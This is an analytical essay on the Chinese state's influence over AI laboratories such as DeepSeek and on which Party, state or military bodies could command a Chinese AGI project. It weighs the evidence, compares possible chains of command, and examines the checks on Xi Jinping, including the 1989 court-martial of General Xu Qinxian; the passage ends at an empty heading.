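DeepSeek is a hard test of the Party's influence because it did not depend on state money when it became famous. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and financed it from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he owned. High-Flyer had reportedly bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale, so DeepSeek began with the money and computing power that a local government would normally offer an AI start-up. Its stated goal is AGI. The Wire China's directory, which marks Party members, does not mark Liang as one.

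DeepSeek's success brought Liang to the leaders' attention. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, he spoke at a meeting that Premier Li Qiang held with experts and business people. On 17 February he attended a symposium where Xi addressed the heads of leading private companies. The meetings and the state media coverage of them show that the leaders valued DeepSeek and wanted the public to know it. They are weak evidence that anyone gave Liang orders, because politicians in many countries like to appear with successful entrepreneurs.

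The reports of pressure are more serious, but they rely on unnamed sources. In March 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees had been forbidden to travel abroad freely and had handed over their passports, and that officials in Zhejiang province were screening investors who wanted to meet the company. In August the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. According to the report, the training runs kept failing even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek has not confirmed either report.

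If the Financial Times was right, the state persuaded a very independent company to try something against its commercial interest, and the attempt delayed the model. But DeepSeek was able to change course when the chips did not work. An official who fully commanded the laboratory could have made it continue, though the model might have been worse. The reported travel restrictions were probably easier to impose, because officials only had to collect passports, not solve an engineering problem.

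A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, but published no evidence that outsiders could check. PLA tenders that name DeepSeek's models do not establish whether the company willingly provided such support.

### State assets or partners?

Hoffman argues in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that Chinese AI models are already mobilisable assets. She analysed the draft of the mobilisation law that the legislature published in April 2026, and her main example is Kimi K3, a model the company Moonshot released that July. The draft extended existing duties on stockpiling and priority supply to data and software. It also called for common civilian and military technical standards and a data system to support mobilisation. Hoffman concludes that the requirement for critical technology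 to serve both civilian and military purposes is permanent, because companies must prepare in peacetime.

Hoffman is right that preparation matters, because officials who already know how many chips each laboratory has, where they are and which engineers maintain them can take over much faster in a crisis. But a company can be a "mobilisable asset" without the state controlling what it does today. The same law applies to builders and hospitals. Hoffman's argument supports the claim that the state could legally reach Moonshot's computers and models during mobilisation, but it doesn't show that the Party is currently directing Moonshot's research.

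Cheng and Lim argue that companies are not mere instruments of the state. They examined 15 companies that the science ministry chose as "AI national champions" between 2017 and 2019, and found that state shareholders held an average of 6.17 percent. Ten had no state equity. Without Hikvision, a surveillance-camera maker in which the state held 41.6 percent, the average falls to about 3.6 percent.

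Ownership is a poor measure of influence here, as Cheng and Lim themselves argue. Their figures generally cover only each group's listed parent company, so they omit a golden share in a Tencent subsidiary and put Tencent's state ownership at zero. The table also omits DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, which became important after the ministry had chosen its champions.

Their evidence on how companies bargain is more persuasive. In 2022 Wuhan allowed Baidu to run fully driverless taxis commercially, although China had no national law on who was liable for accidents. Baidu had more than 400 of them there by 2024. Local officials are judged partly on economic and technological results, so they need successful companies and will relax rules to attract them. Companies also help write the rules. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat on a national political advisory body to propose policies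 for self-driving cars, and Tencent's founder submitted more than 50 proposals to the National People's Congress.

Cheng and Lim found a contract that required the facial-recognition company Yitu to return or delete all the data it received from a railway police bureau. They use it to show that companies do not get free access to government data. The same contract required Yitu to give the bureau the source code for its custom-made software and keep no copy. A state customer can therefore often get a company's technology by buying it, without using any of the laws that Pence may have had in mind.

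In almost all of these examples, officials and companies wanted similar things. Wuhan's government and Baidu, for instance, both wanted driverless taxis. Cheng and Lim's account describes everyday relations well, but it provides little evidence about what would happen in a direct conflict with the Party's leaders, such as if Xi wanted a laboratory to stop selling its models and work in secret, and its founder refused. Cheng and Lim do not claim to have found every channel of state influence, and they allow that undisclosed arrangements may exist.

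In April 2025 the legislature passed a law to promote the private sector, which might seem to protect founders in such a conflict. Writing in The Wire China that year, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke took the law's promise of stronger business rights as a signal that the state was relaxing its control, though they acknowledged that the reforms were at an early stage. They also saw no sign of a large Chinese investment in an AGI project like the Manhattan Project.

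The 2025 law may well help a company whose local government invents fines or refuses to pay its bills. But 16 months later, the same legislature widened the state's power to take property for mobilisation. Xi can want both, because a prosperous private sector gives him more to mobilise. The law is evidence that the Party currently prefers to leave companies in private hands, but a founder could not rely on it if that preference changed.

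### How fast a company could change hands

The Party can stop a company within days. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Ant was one of the most valuable private companies in the country, but it had no effective way to resist.

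No documented case shows the Party turning a leading AI laboratory into part of a secret state project, so any timetable for that is an inference. It would probably look something like this:

1. Within days, officials could block a model's release, stop its founder from leaving the country and prevent a sale of the company.
2. Within weeks, they could obtain copies of its models and code, place their own people in the building and reserve part of its computing power.
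3. Within months, they could redirect much of its research, if most of the scientists stayed and cooperated.
4. Combining several rival laboratories would probably take longer, because they use different software and their staff are used to competing.

The first two stages need little more than obedience from managers. In the third, scientists would have to keep having good ideas for an employer they had not chosen. Officials can forbid a researcher to travel, but it is much harder to tell whether he is doing his best work. Higher pay, more chips and patriotism might persuade many researchers to cooperate, and a founder who supported the project would make the change much faster. Liang already wants to build AGI, so he might accept state computing power but resist an order to stop publishing.

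The state would also have to replace the laboratory's lost sales and perhaps its private investment. Shenzhen's annual subsidy for AI research and training would cover little of the cost if one city had to support several leading laboratories. Central leaders would have to provide most of the money and decide which laboratories received it.

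## The bodies that could command a Chinese AGI project

No Chinese leader has announced that the central government will fund and direct a state AGI project. Analysts who read the same official documents disagree about whether the Party wants one. The Party's view of AI would affect who commands the project, because leaders who see AI mainly as a tool for factories would put different people in charge than leaders who expect it to decide a war.

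### What the state already pays for

The best-known centre of state-backed AGI research in China is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which Beijing's city government and the science and education ministries set up in 2020 with Peking and Tsinghua universities (Johnson, 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*). Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, is a computer-vision specialist who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. BIGAI aims to build "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of a human. Its approach is partly based on the brain, whereas DeepSeek and Zhipu concentrate on large language models.

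A 2025 CSET study by William Hannas and colleagues describes Wuhan as a pilot for "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Researchers, officials and companies there use AI in production, commerce and the supervision of social life, and hope the resulting data will make it more general. Hannas and colleagues see this as an alternative path to AGI that the government could extend to the whole country.

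Smaller ventures elsewhere include an institute in Chongqing and a new university research centre in Hefei (Chan 2026, *Does China care about AGI?*). In December 2023 Anhui province helped host a national AGI competition with more than 300 teams and offered some of the winners subsidies to move there, which is how Chinese provinces attract most new industries. The known ventures are civilian and mostly local, and nobody has shown that a central body directs them as one programme.

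The main national policy is the "AI+" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025 with goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. It aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption and public services. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that by December 2026 officials claimed AI had reached more than 80 percent of key industries and the country had over 30 national bases for testing applications. Their next priorities included mining, work at heights and disaster response.

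### A phrase with two meanings

Johnson argues that AGI is nevertheless a top-priority project for the Party. In his view, a single strategy combines applications, which bring growth and public support, with advanced research, which should give China a general intelligence that no foreign supplier can withhold. He finds this strategy in the national AI plan of 2017, Xi's speeches to the Politburo in 2018 and 2025, and the AI+ plan.

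Johnson's reading depends heavily on the translation of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Chan finds the phrase once in the 2017 plan, in passing, and not at all in the AI+ plan. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use it in his 2018 speech, but thinks the speech presupposed the ambition. He also cites a June 2025 meeting where the industry ministry told its officials to plan for "general large models and industry-specific large models". But the ministry was contrasting general models with specialised ones, so it probably meant models that can do many jobs, like those behind an ordinary chatbot.

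The best evidence for Johnson's case, which he doesn't mention, is that the Politburo called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* at a meeting in the spring of 2023. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, this was the first time China's top leaders had used the phrase. ChinaTalk presents a debate between a believer and a sceptic about whether China is racing towards AGI, and mostly sides with the sceptic. The sceptic responds to the evidence of the meeting by citing a *People's Daily* article published a couple of months later, which distinguished general AI from "specialised" AI that can do only set tasks. On this reading, the Politburo meant a system that can do several things, not one that could outthink a person.

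Chan, who is also a sceptic, quotes the article at greater length, but the longer passage supports the sceptics' case less well. It gives "strong AI" as another name for general AI and describes a system that reasons from one case to another as people do and solves new problems creatively. That is fairly close to what American researchers mean by AGI. But the article conveys no urgency, since it also places the technology in its "early stages".

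Chinese company leaders are much clearer about what they mean by AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has defined it as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and predicted that a superintelligence able to improve itself will follow. The same Chinese words can therefore mean different things in Wu's speech and in a ministry's circular, so translating them is not enough to determine what the Politburo wants.

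Spending is better evidence, and in early 2025 it supported the sceptics. ChinaTalk's sceptic points to a funding round in which the industry ministry listed AGI beside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and asked for data centres with 1,024 AI chips. American companies were then building clusters of 100,000. China had added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of that size, but had scattered them among small data centres, many of which were partly idle. The Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, but the money was also for robots, new materials and biological manufacturing.

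Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke saw no sign of a Manhattan Project. A reason they give in The Wire China is that most of the Party's influential advisers think today's methods are a step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. If the leaders share that view, they would see a crash programme as a waste of scarce chips.

Johnson shows that the Party wants advanced general models and permits officials to name AGI as a goal, but not that it ranks AGI above its other technological aims or that anyone runs a central programme. The sceptics' case also rests partly on what published documents leave out, and the Chinese authorities have omitted sensitive plans from such documents before. Neither side can settle the matter from texts, so Chan looks at what the government does.

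### The evidence from 2026

Chan proposed three signs of a race in February 2026: unrestricted imports of foreign AI chips, central control of computing power, and a shift from open to closed models. Two later sources allow an update to his list. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) is an account by four specialists of the World AI Conference held in Shanghai in July. *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026) summarises a plan for national computing networks that three state bodies issued in November.

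| Sign of a race | What Chan saw in February 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of foreign AI chips | Beijing limited purchases of Nvidia's H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers | Leading laboratories still relied largely on Nvidia chips outside China for training |
| Central control of computing power | A slow effort to link scattered data centres, with no takeover of Alibaba's or Tencent's | Three civilian agencies planned clusters of more than 10,000 chips by 2030 |
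| Closed models | Leading laboratories released open versions of their best models, with official support | Xi praised openness, but officials reportedly considered limits on exporting the most advanced models |

The planned clusters are about ten times the size of those the industry ministry had asked for. But they belong to a programme for 6G, submarine cables and computing services that China hopes to sell abroad, so they look like commercial infrastructure.

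The reports about closed models are harder to interpret. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that officials had talked with the big technology companies about restricting foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. But laboratory leaders told Graylin they had felt no pressure to close their models. He thinks the laboratories may not know about the plan, officials may disagree about it, or it may be narrower than a general move to closed models. An export restriction would also fall well short of a secret project, since a company could still sell the model in China.

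Xi's keynote speech (2026) to the conference on 17 July does not contain the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Xi encouraged open-source development and listed the AI+ plan among China's recent efforts. He called for AI to remain under human control at all times and for governments to improve their measures against losing control of it. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by scholars, suggests that he may have become more worried about AI behaving unpredictably. It adds that the Party's idea of human control seems to include preserving human judgement and power, which is broader than the Western concern with superintelligence.

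Loke takes the speech as confirmation that China has rejected an arms race in which a lead of a few months decides the outcome. The speech is only moderate evidence for this, because Xi was addressing foreign guests just after 29 countries had signed up to an AI organisation headquartered in Shanghai, and he was unlikely to reveal a secret programme there.

Speeches to Chinese audiences have been more martial in tone but similar in content. At a technology park near Beijing in February, Xi told researchers and business people to make full use of China's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which summarised a New York Times report. The chips on show there included some designed for nuclear missiles. In July Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier responsible for science, asked the country's leading scientists to use the system for mobilising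 resources nationwide, but he talked about using AI to speed up scientific research (Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026)). China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that the state planning agency promised in November to deepen the AI+ plan until 2030.

On the public evidence, China has an enormous programme to apply AI, several modest AGI institutes and some very ambitious companies, but no central crash programme to build AGI. A small secret effort could exist without leaving public signs, but one large enough to compete with the leading American laboratories would be much harder to hide because it would need so many chips and well-known scientists.

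### The claimants

If the leaders changed their minds, the Central Science and Technology Commission would have the strongest bureaucratic claim to command an AGI project. The Party created it in 2023 to replace four government groups, one of which the premier had chaired. As Cheung explains, it sets science strategy, chooses major national projects and coordinates the national laboratories. Ding, who trained as a materials scientist, heads the commission. He spent ten years as Xi's chief of staff and sits on the Standing Committee, so he can take a problem straight to Xi, much as Zhou Enlai could with Mao.

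The science ministry acts as the commission's secretariat, so the commission has far more staff than most Party commissions. It met about every three months in its first year. By mid-2024 it had approved several major projects, but only one, on minerals deep underground, had become public by late 2025. The commission also has "special groups" whose members and subjects are secret. It could therefore start an AGI project without announcing it, although there is no evidence that it has.

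Cheung describes a division of labour among three bodies. Ding's commission deals mainly with civilian science, the fusion commission with dual-use technology, and a group inside the CMC, named after the 995 weapons programme, with defence technology. AI belongs to all three fields. The fusion commission has the highest-ranking chairman, Xi, who took the post in 2017, but it has no laboratories of its own, and there has been little public evidence of its activity in recent years.

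The CMC also has a Science and Technology Commission, which is separate from Ding's. The CMC's commission sponsors military research and knows what the PLA wants from AI, but it is not known to run a laboratory that could train a leading model.

The PLA's information and cyber forces would be more likely to operate a finished system than to build one. Xi created the Strategic Support Force at the end of 2015, which put the PLA's space, cyber and electronic-warfare units and its main communications networks under one headquarters. He dissolved it on 19 April 2024. The space and cyber units became the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force, while a new Information Support Force took over the networks that connect the rest of the PLA. All three answer directly to the CMC.

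The PLA has never fully explained this change, but it matters for AI. A military AI system would need the Information Support Force's networks and data, and the Cyberspace Force would probably be one of its main users. Until 2024 one general commanded both. Now their chains of command meet only at the CMC, so no officer below that level could combine the two on his own authority. Xi had earlier broken up the four general departments in much the same way.

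### Three chains of command

The Party could combine these bodies in at least three ways. The arrangements in the table are inferences from how it has run its army and bomb programme and dealt with companies.

| | Party science leaders | Special committee | Direct CMC command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who turns Xi's decision into orders | Ding's commission, through ministries and company managers | A member of the Standing Committee, through the ministers and generals on the committee | The CMC, through its own departments and forces |
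| Who holds the trained parameters | The companies | A state institute with guarded data centres | A PLA unit |
| Who controls the chips | The companies, state clouds and foreign data centres | The committee, which rations them | The PLA, with more from civilians if the state mobilises |
| Role of commissars | None, though companies have Party cells | They serve in the units that guard the sites | They share command of the project's units |

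If Xi ordered a leading private laboratory to withhold its next model and spend six months training it to do AI research, the order would take a very different route under each arrangement.

#### Party science leaders and private laboratories

Ding's commission would adopt the order as a national project. The science ministry would find the money, the industry ministry would look for chips, and the laboratory's chief executive would tell his staff to stop preparing the release. Each could bargain. The chief executive might ask for compensation for lost sales, and the industry ministry might already have promised the chips to someone else. The PLA would be a future customer. It may also have a seat on the commission, but the full membership is secret.

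This arrangement needs the fewest changes, which is the best reason to expect it. The companies already employ most of the people who can train a leading model, and the state has been building closer ties with them through subsidies and investment. Beijing's city government gives companies in the technology park that Xi visited free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. Graylin reports that central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups, and that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. He thinks its valuation depends partly on an expectation of state support. If Graylin is right, DeepSeek is considerably less independent than it was in early 2025. Other founders resist state shareholders because having them can be a liability abroad.

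Its weakness is that the chips may be in another country. Chinese laboratories train their best models largely on advanced Nvidia hardware that they reach through foreign partners, according to Graylin and colleagues. A foreign government could have that hardware switched off, and its intelligence service might learn what the laboratory was doing. A secret project would probably have to move to Chinese chips. At the July conference, Huawei showed a system that links up to 8,192 chips to work much like one large computer, but users of Huawei's chips say they are about two generations behind the leading foreign ones.

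The project would probably leave traces because so many civilian offices would take part. Cheung learned how often Ding's commission met from a report by Beijing's municipal science committee, and the natural resources ministry revealed that its minister was a member. A similar passing mention of an AI project of the commission, together with several rival laboratories receiving state chips at about the same time, would be the sign to look for. The companies would go on selling their ordinary products.

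#### A special committee under the Standing Committee

A special committee would follow the example of 1962. The premier or Ding would chair it, and its members would include the ministers who control money, chips and electricity, at least one general, and perhaps the heads of the main laboratories. They would decide matters in one meeting that Ding's commission would have to negotiate. The laboratory's scientists would move to a guarded state site, the industry minister would assign them chips, and the chairman would report to Xi.

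Commissars would have a limited role. The PLA units guarding the data centres would have commissars, as all PLA units do, but the scientists would answer to the Party committee of a civilian institute. The nuclear ministry had a similar arrangement in the 1960s.

The main evidence for this arrangement is that the Party has twice put weapons it considered urgent under direct leadership from the top, first the bomb and then the 995 programme. ChinaTalk notes that Xi likes to cite "two bombs, one satellite" as a model, though he had not applied it to AGI by early 2025. A committee of this kind could start quietly, as one of the special groups inside Ding's commission, and add generals later.

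But Xi has spent a decade cutting links between civilian leaders and the PLA, and a powerful special committee would create a new one. Its military members would also be hard to choose. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that Zhang Shengmin was the only general left on the CMC in late October 2026. He owes his position to investigating other officers, so he could detect theft from an AI project more easily than he could judge whether the project was working.

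The clearest sign of a state AGI project would be a concentration of researchers and chips. Senior researchers from competing companies would stop publishing at about the same time, and large numbers of chips would go to one or two domestic sites with no obvious commercial owner. Graylin and colleagues expect the government to help chipmakers allocate new advanced production capacity, so officials may already have a way to ration chips. Rationing would become a warning sign if the laboratories' usual suppliers suddenly had no chips to sell them.

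#### Direct command by the CMC

Under direct command, Xi would give the order as CMC chairman, without going through the premier, Ding or any ministry. The 995 group or the CMC's Science and Technology Commission would manage the research, and the Information Support Force or the Cyberspace Force would probably run the system. The laboratory's staff would become soldiers or civilian employees of the PLA.

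The full system of dual command would then apply. A commissar would serve beside the institute's commander, and political staff would keep the researchers' files. Scientists who doubted that the model was safe would have to raise this with people who controlled their promotions. The commissar could monitor loyalty, but he probably could not tell whether a failed training run was due to sabotage, incompetence or bad luck.

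The need for secrecy favours this arrangement, since the PLA already has closed networks, guarded sites and its own courts. The chairman's authority also favours it, because no other civilian could interfere. According to a US congressional report, a PLA cyber unit visited Zhipu several times, which suggests that the military wants more from laboratories than it can download.

The rest of the evidence weighs against PLA command. The PLA's known AI contracts are small and scattered, and few of the best researchers work for it. Xi has just purged the officials who managed its equipment and promotions, so he has little reason to trust the PLA with a technology he would find even harder to inspect. Under PLA command, the company would also lose its foreign customers and probably its foreign chips.

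Direct command is more plausible later, once a system already works. A civilian ministry built China's bomb, and the PLA then took custody of the warheads. An AI project could similarly pass from Ding's commission to a special committee and then to the CMC. The final handover would be more complicated than it was for a warhead, because the developers would have to keep repairing and improving the system. The PLA would have to either give civilians daily access or train soldiers to replace them.

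The signs would include PLA units recruiting people who can train very large models, military construction next to a large new data centre, and an abrupt end to a laboratory's training runs abroad. The clearest sign would be an order to mobilise AI companies for defence, which is also the sign the leaders would most want to avoid giving.

### The centralised project in *AI 2027*

The best-known picture of a Chinese AGI project comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, China's leader decides in mid-2026 that the country is falling behind and commits to a national effort. Chinese AI companies first have to share their findings. Over the following year, the best researchers join a group led by a fictional company, "DeepCent", and move to a secure zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power station on China's east coast. The group uses nearly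 half of the country's AI computing power, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the zone. Chinese spies later steal the leading American model.

This arrangement is closest to the special committee, because the state concentrates people and chips without putting soldiers in charge of the research. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose plausible steps, since sharing findings is easier to impose than a merger, and a single site is easier to guard than several. They say much less about who would run the zone. In their story, officials and companies carry out the leader's decisions, whereas the real fusion commission struggled to get local officials and arms companies to cooperate even with Xi as its chairman.

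The scenario's date for China's change of course has passed without visible centralisation, though it could still happen. In July 2026 Xi was promoting open-source AI, rival companies were releasing their own models, and no comparable zone had come to light. There is also a practical obstacle. Much of the best hardware the Chinese laboratories use is abroad and would stay there, so a leader who ordered them all into one zone in China would have less computing power for a time.

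### One man at the end of every chain

All three chains lead to Xi. Ding's commission reports to him as General Secretary, directly or through the Standing Committee. A special committee would refer its hardest choices to him, as Zhou's did to Mao. The CMC takes its orders from him as chairman. An official who lost an argument in one chain could not appeal to a different leader through another.

The choice of chain of command would still affect what Xi heard and how quickly people obeyed him. Civilian ministries would bring him complaints about cost and lost sales that military officers might keep to themselves. The choice would also determine who had daily access to the system, and so who could use it if Xi fell ill or died.

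As long as Xi is both General Secretary and CMC chairman, nobody has to decide whether AGI is a military matter. If two people held these posts, this would become one of the most important questions in Chinese politics, because the chairman is responsible for military matters and the Party's civilian leaders are responsible for science policy. The General Secretary could claim a project under Ding's commission, and the chairman could claim one under the CMC. Both could claim a special committee with military members, but its guards would take orders only from the chairman.

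Different people have held the two posts before. In 1989 Zhao Ziyang was General Secretary, but Deng chaired the CMC and prevailed in the dispute over martial law. Jiang Zemin gave up the Party leadership in 2002 but stayed on as CMC chairman for almost two more years, which left his successor, Hu Jintao, without full authority over the army. In both cases the chairman was also older and better connected, so it is hard to tell how much of his advantage came from the post.

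The Party and the army do not look likely to have separate leaders soon. Xi, who is 73, is almost certain to win a fourth term at the 2027 congress, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China adopts measures to tighten discipline in Communist Party* (2026). But he could eventually do what Deng and Jiang did, and keep control of the army while someone else led the Party.

Two leaders could also end up with two AGI projects, because an AI system can be copied. In 1989 there was only one army to command. The General Secretary might keep one copy with the civilian scientists and the chairman another on a military network. Each would then have a powerful system that the other did not control, and a reason to improve his own system faster than his rival.

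## What could check whoever commands

A rival with his own copy of an AGI would limit how China's leader could use his, but only by bringing the country close to civil war. The constitution provides a more orderly check. It lets the National People's Congress, the legislature, elect and remove the chairman of the state Central Military Commission.

### What legislators may ask the chairman

According to the English text in NPC Observer's *PRC Constitution (2018)* (2023), the chairman is "responsible" to the Congress and its standing committee. The State Council, which the premier heads, is also responsible to them, but legislators have more ways to hold the premier to account.

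| | Premier and State Council | Chairman and CMC |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the head? | The Congress, after the president nominates him | The Congress |
| Can the Congress remove him? | Yes | Yes |
| Does its standing committee oversee the work? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the body report to the Congress? | Yes | The text mentions no such duty |
| Can legislators put formal questions to it? | Yes | The text mentions no such right |
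| Does the national auditor examine its accounts? | Yes, those of its departments | The text does not list it |
| How long can the head serve? | Two terms in a row | No limit |

Legislators who suspected the chairman of misusing an AI system could dismiss him, but they would have no stated right to question him first or see his accounts. They could set up an investigation committee, and every state body would have to give it the material it needed. The Congress is not known to have used such a committee against the army. It normally meets only once a year, and it chooses the CMC's other members from the chairman's nominations.

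Paltiel (1995), in *Civil-Military Relations in China*, examines whether the army stands in the way of constitutional government. According to Paltiel, the drafters of the 1982 constitution argued about whether to mention the state's command of the army at all, and nobody proposed taking the army away from the Party. Paltiel calls the resulting state commission a "legal fiction", because the Party's existing commission simply acquired a second name. The legislature's legal authority could in theory conflict with the army's duty to obey the Party, but this does not happen in practice because the Party dominates the legislature.

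The Congress had its best chance to act in May 1989. Some members of its standing committee petitioned for an emergency session on martial law, but its chairman, Wan Li, announced his support for martial law before a session could be held. In 2026 the standing committee removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the state's CMC, seven months after the Party put them under investigation. The committee can complete a dismissal that Party leaders have decided on, but there is no sign that it could start one.

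### Colleagues in the Party

The Central Committee has a better claim to control the chairman, because it formally chooses the Party's CMC. At a plenum in June 1981, it replaced Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen successor, as both Party leader and CMC chairman. By then Deng Xiaoping had the support of most Party elders and senior generals, so the committee was confirming the result of a struggle Hua had already lost.

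To repeat this against Xi, members would have to find out who agreed with them and then organise. The Party forbids factions, and the Politburo accused Zhang Youxia of forming a clique, so even these preparations would be an offence. Many members have also seen colleagues punished for displeasing the leader. Attendance at the October 2026 plenum was the lowest since Mao's time, according to Neil Thomas's calculation in NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). The committee promoted ten alternates to fill the seats of members it had punished, Mint reports, and these ten owe their full membership to the purge.

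The plenum's communiqué, which HK01 published in Chinese, calls for more democracy inside the Party, stricter rules for collective decisions, and regulation of how "number one" officials use their power. A "number one" is the head of any party committee or organisation, so the phrase could in principle cover Xi. But the same sentence also calls for stronger centralised leadership by the Party's central authorities, and Xi presented the draft resolution to the meeting, so the rules are probably meant for provincial secretaries and ministers.

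The Standing Committee should be able to check a commander faster than a plenum could, since it has few members and can meet at short notice, but in 1989 it did little to restrain a CMC chairman who had decided on martial law. On 17 May the leaders met at the home of Deng, who chaired the CMC but no longer sat on the Standing Committee. 8964 Museum, drawing on Premier Li Peng's diaries, records that three of the committee's five members agreed to martial law, Hu Qili expressed concern, and Zhao Ziyang, the Party's General Secretary, opposed it. Li wanted martial law and had reasons to present Zhao as isolated. War on the Rocks instead reports that Zhao accepted the decision but refused to enforce it. In both accounts, Zhao objected and the operation went ahead.

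Xi is both general secretary of the Party, as Zhao was, and chairman of the Central Military Commission, as Deng was. Since 2022 his allies and former subordinates have filled the Standing Committee. They can still argue with him in private, where outsiders would not hear about it, but no colleague has an independent power base from which to refuse him.

### Watchdogs that report to the chairman

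The army's discipline inspectors, prosecutors and auditors can check people below the chairman. If a general ran an AGI project for Xi, they might discover that the general was selling computing time or concealing failed tests. They could not investigate Xi, because they all report to the Central Military Commission, which he chairs.

These bodies are useful to Xi partly because there are several of them. An inspector who hides something has to worry that a prosecutor or a personnel officer will report it. Xi's reforms of 2015 and 2016 were supposed to give him several such sources of information, but Wuthnow finds that the purge has undone this. Xi removed leaders of the Political Work Department, the Political and Legal Affairs Commission and the military courts, and there were signs of turmoil in the General Office, which controls his papers. Only the CMC Discipline Inspection Commission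 escaped. Wuthnow warns that power has moved into this opaque body, which may develop interests of its own to protect.

The commission now has a new leader, Zhang Shuguang. Xi promoted him to full general on 3 July 2026, and China's State Council (2026) identified him as head of both discipline inspection and supervision in the CMC. Zhang Shengmin, who had run the commission during the purge, presided over the ceremony. Zhang Shuguang might give Xi a second view of his predecessor's work, but he is an insider who once directed the bureau that reviews the inspectors' cases, according to IDSA's *China Military Digest July 2026* (2026). The Strategist's *With the promotion of new generals, Xi prioritises internal control* describes the appointment as a sign that internal control is Xi's top priority.

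On paper, military courts are tied to civilian institutions, because the legislature's standing committee appoints the president of the military court and the chief military prosecutor on the recommendation of civilian judicial leaders. According to a Chinese textbook that Paltiel quotes, these bodies must obey the Party's leadership while exercising independent judgement, and the Party's leadership guarantees that independence. An officer who disobeyed the Party's leaders could expect little help from such a court, and a general who had disobeyed them received little in 1990.

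### The general who refused

In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 90 miles south of Beijing. He refused to lead it into the capital against the student protests. A military court sent him to prison for five years, and he was not allowed to live in Beijing after his release, according to the journalist Yang Jisheng, whose account O'Neill summarises in *The story of an army commander who disobeyed Deng*.

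For decades outsiders knew the case mainly through such second-hand accounts. Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025) reports that a six-hour video of the trial appeared online on 25 November 2025. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to 17 March 1990. The fullest details here come from Human Rights in China's English transcript, *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), which summarises some passages.

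Xu was in hospital in Beijing with kidney stones when his headquarters telephoned at noon on 18 May. At about four o'clock he met the leaders of the Beijing Military Region. They told him that the 38th had to have 15,000 soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles in the city by 20 May, with weapons and ammunition. He asked what they meant by "other weapons", and they said heavy machine guns.

He then objected that the protests were a mass political movement and that the leaders should deal with them mainly by political means. If they needed force, he said, the police and the paramilitary police should be enough. If they insisted on using the army, it could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. In a war, soldiers know where the enemy is, he said, but here good and bad people would be mixed together. He suggested that the Politburo, the State Council and the CMC discuss the matter properly, and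 that the National People's Congress might discuss it too. When the regional leaders pressed him, he replied, "Superiors can appoint me, and they can also dismiss me."

The prosecution claimed that Xu had gone further and said such an order should come from the state, not the Party. This would have been a direct attack on the Party's absolute leadership, and Xu denied it in court. Both sides had reasons to distort the truth, since Xu was trying to reduce his sentence and the regional leaders had to explain how they had lost control of a general. But even by his own account, Xu had asked, while a serving commander, whether the legislature should have a say in how the Party used its army. He did so before the government declared martial law on 20 May.

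Xu's refusal also looks less complete in the video than in the legend. Soon after five o'clock he went to the region's operations room and, under pressure, passed the order by secure telephone to Wang Fuyi, the 38th's political commissar. According to Wang, Xu said he could not command the operation and the others should decide who would. Xu told the court he thought the unit should carry out the order, although he did not want to take part himself. His lawyer said Xu had later offered to join in.

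Xu's refusal did not stop the operation, mainly because every unit had two leaders. Wang, the 38th's other leader, also had authority to act, and he had his orders about an hour after Xu first heard them. A new commander took over, and the 38th went into Beijing. It was also one of more than a dozen group armies that sent troops. Xu made no attempt to stop his own unit, and he had no safe way to find out which other commanders felt as he did.

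Others shared his doubts. Seven senior commanders signed a petition asking the leaders to withdraw the troops, according to MCLC's *army discord*, a repost of a 2014 New York Times article. One division commander reportedly kept his men in the eastern suburbs and pretended his radio had broken. The leaders ignored the petition and managed without the division. Civilians delayed the army far longer than any general did. Crowds blocked the first columns in the streets, and the leaders waited two weeks before trying again with lethal force.

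The Beijing Military Region, which Xu had disobeyed, also tried him. Its prosecutors brought the case to its own court, and its commissar, deputy commander and chief of staff gave evidence against him. Xu complained that the prosecutors had applied a wartime offence to a situation that was not a war. To show the harm he had done, they read out foreign news reports and a leaflet that called him a hero of democracy. They seem to have worried more that others would follow his example than about the military effect of his refusal.

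### People who are harder to replace

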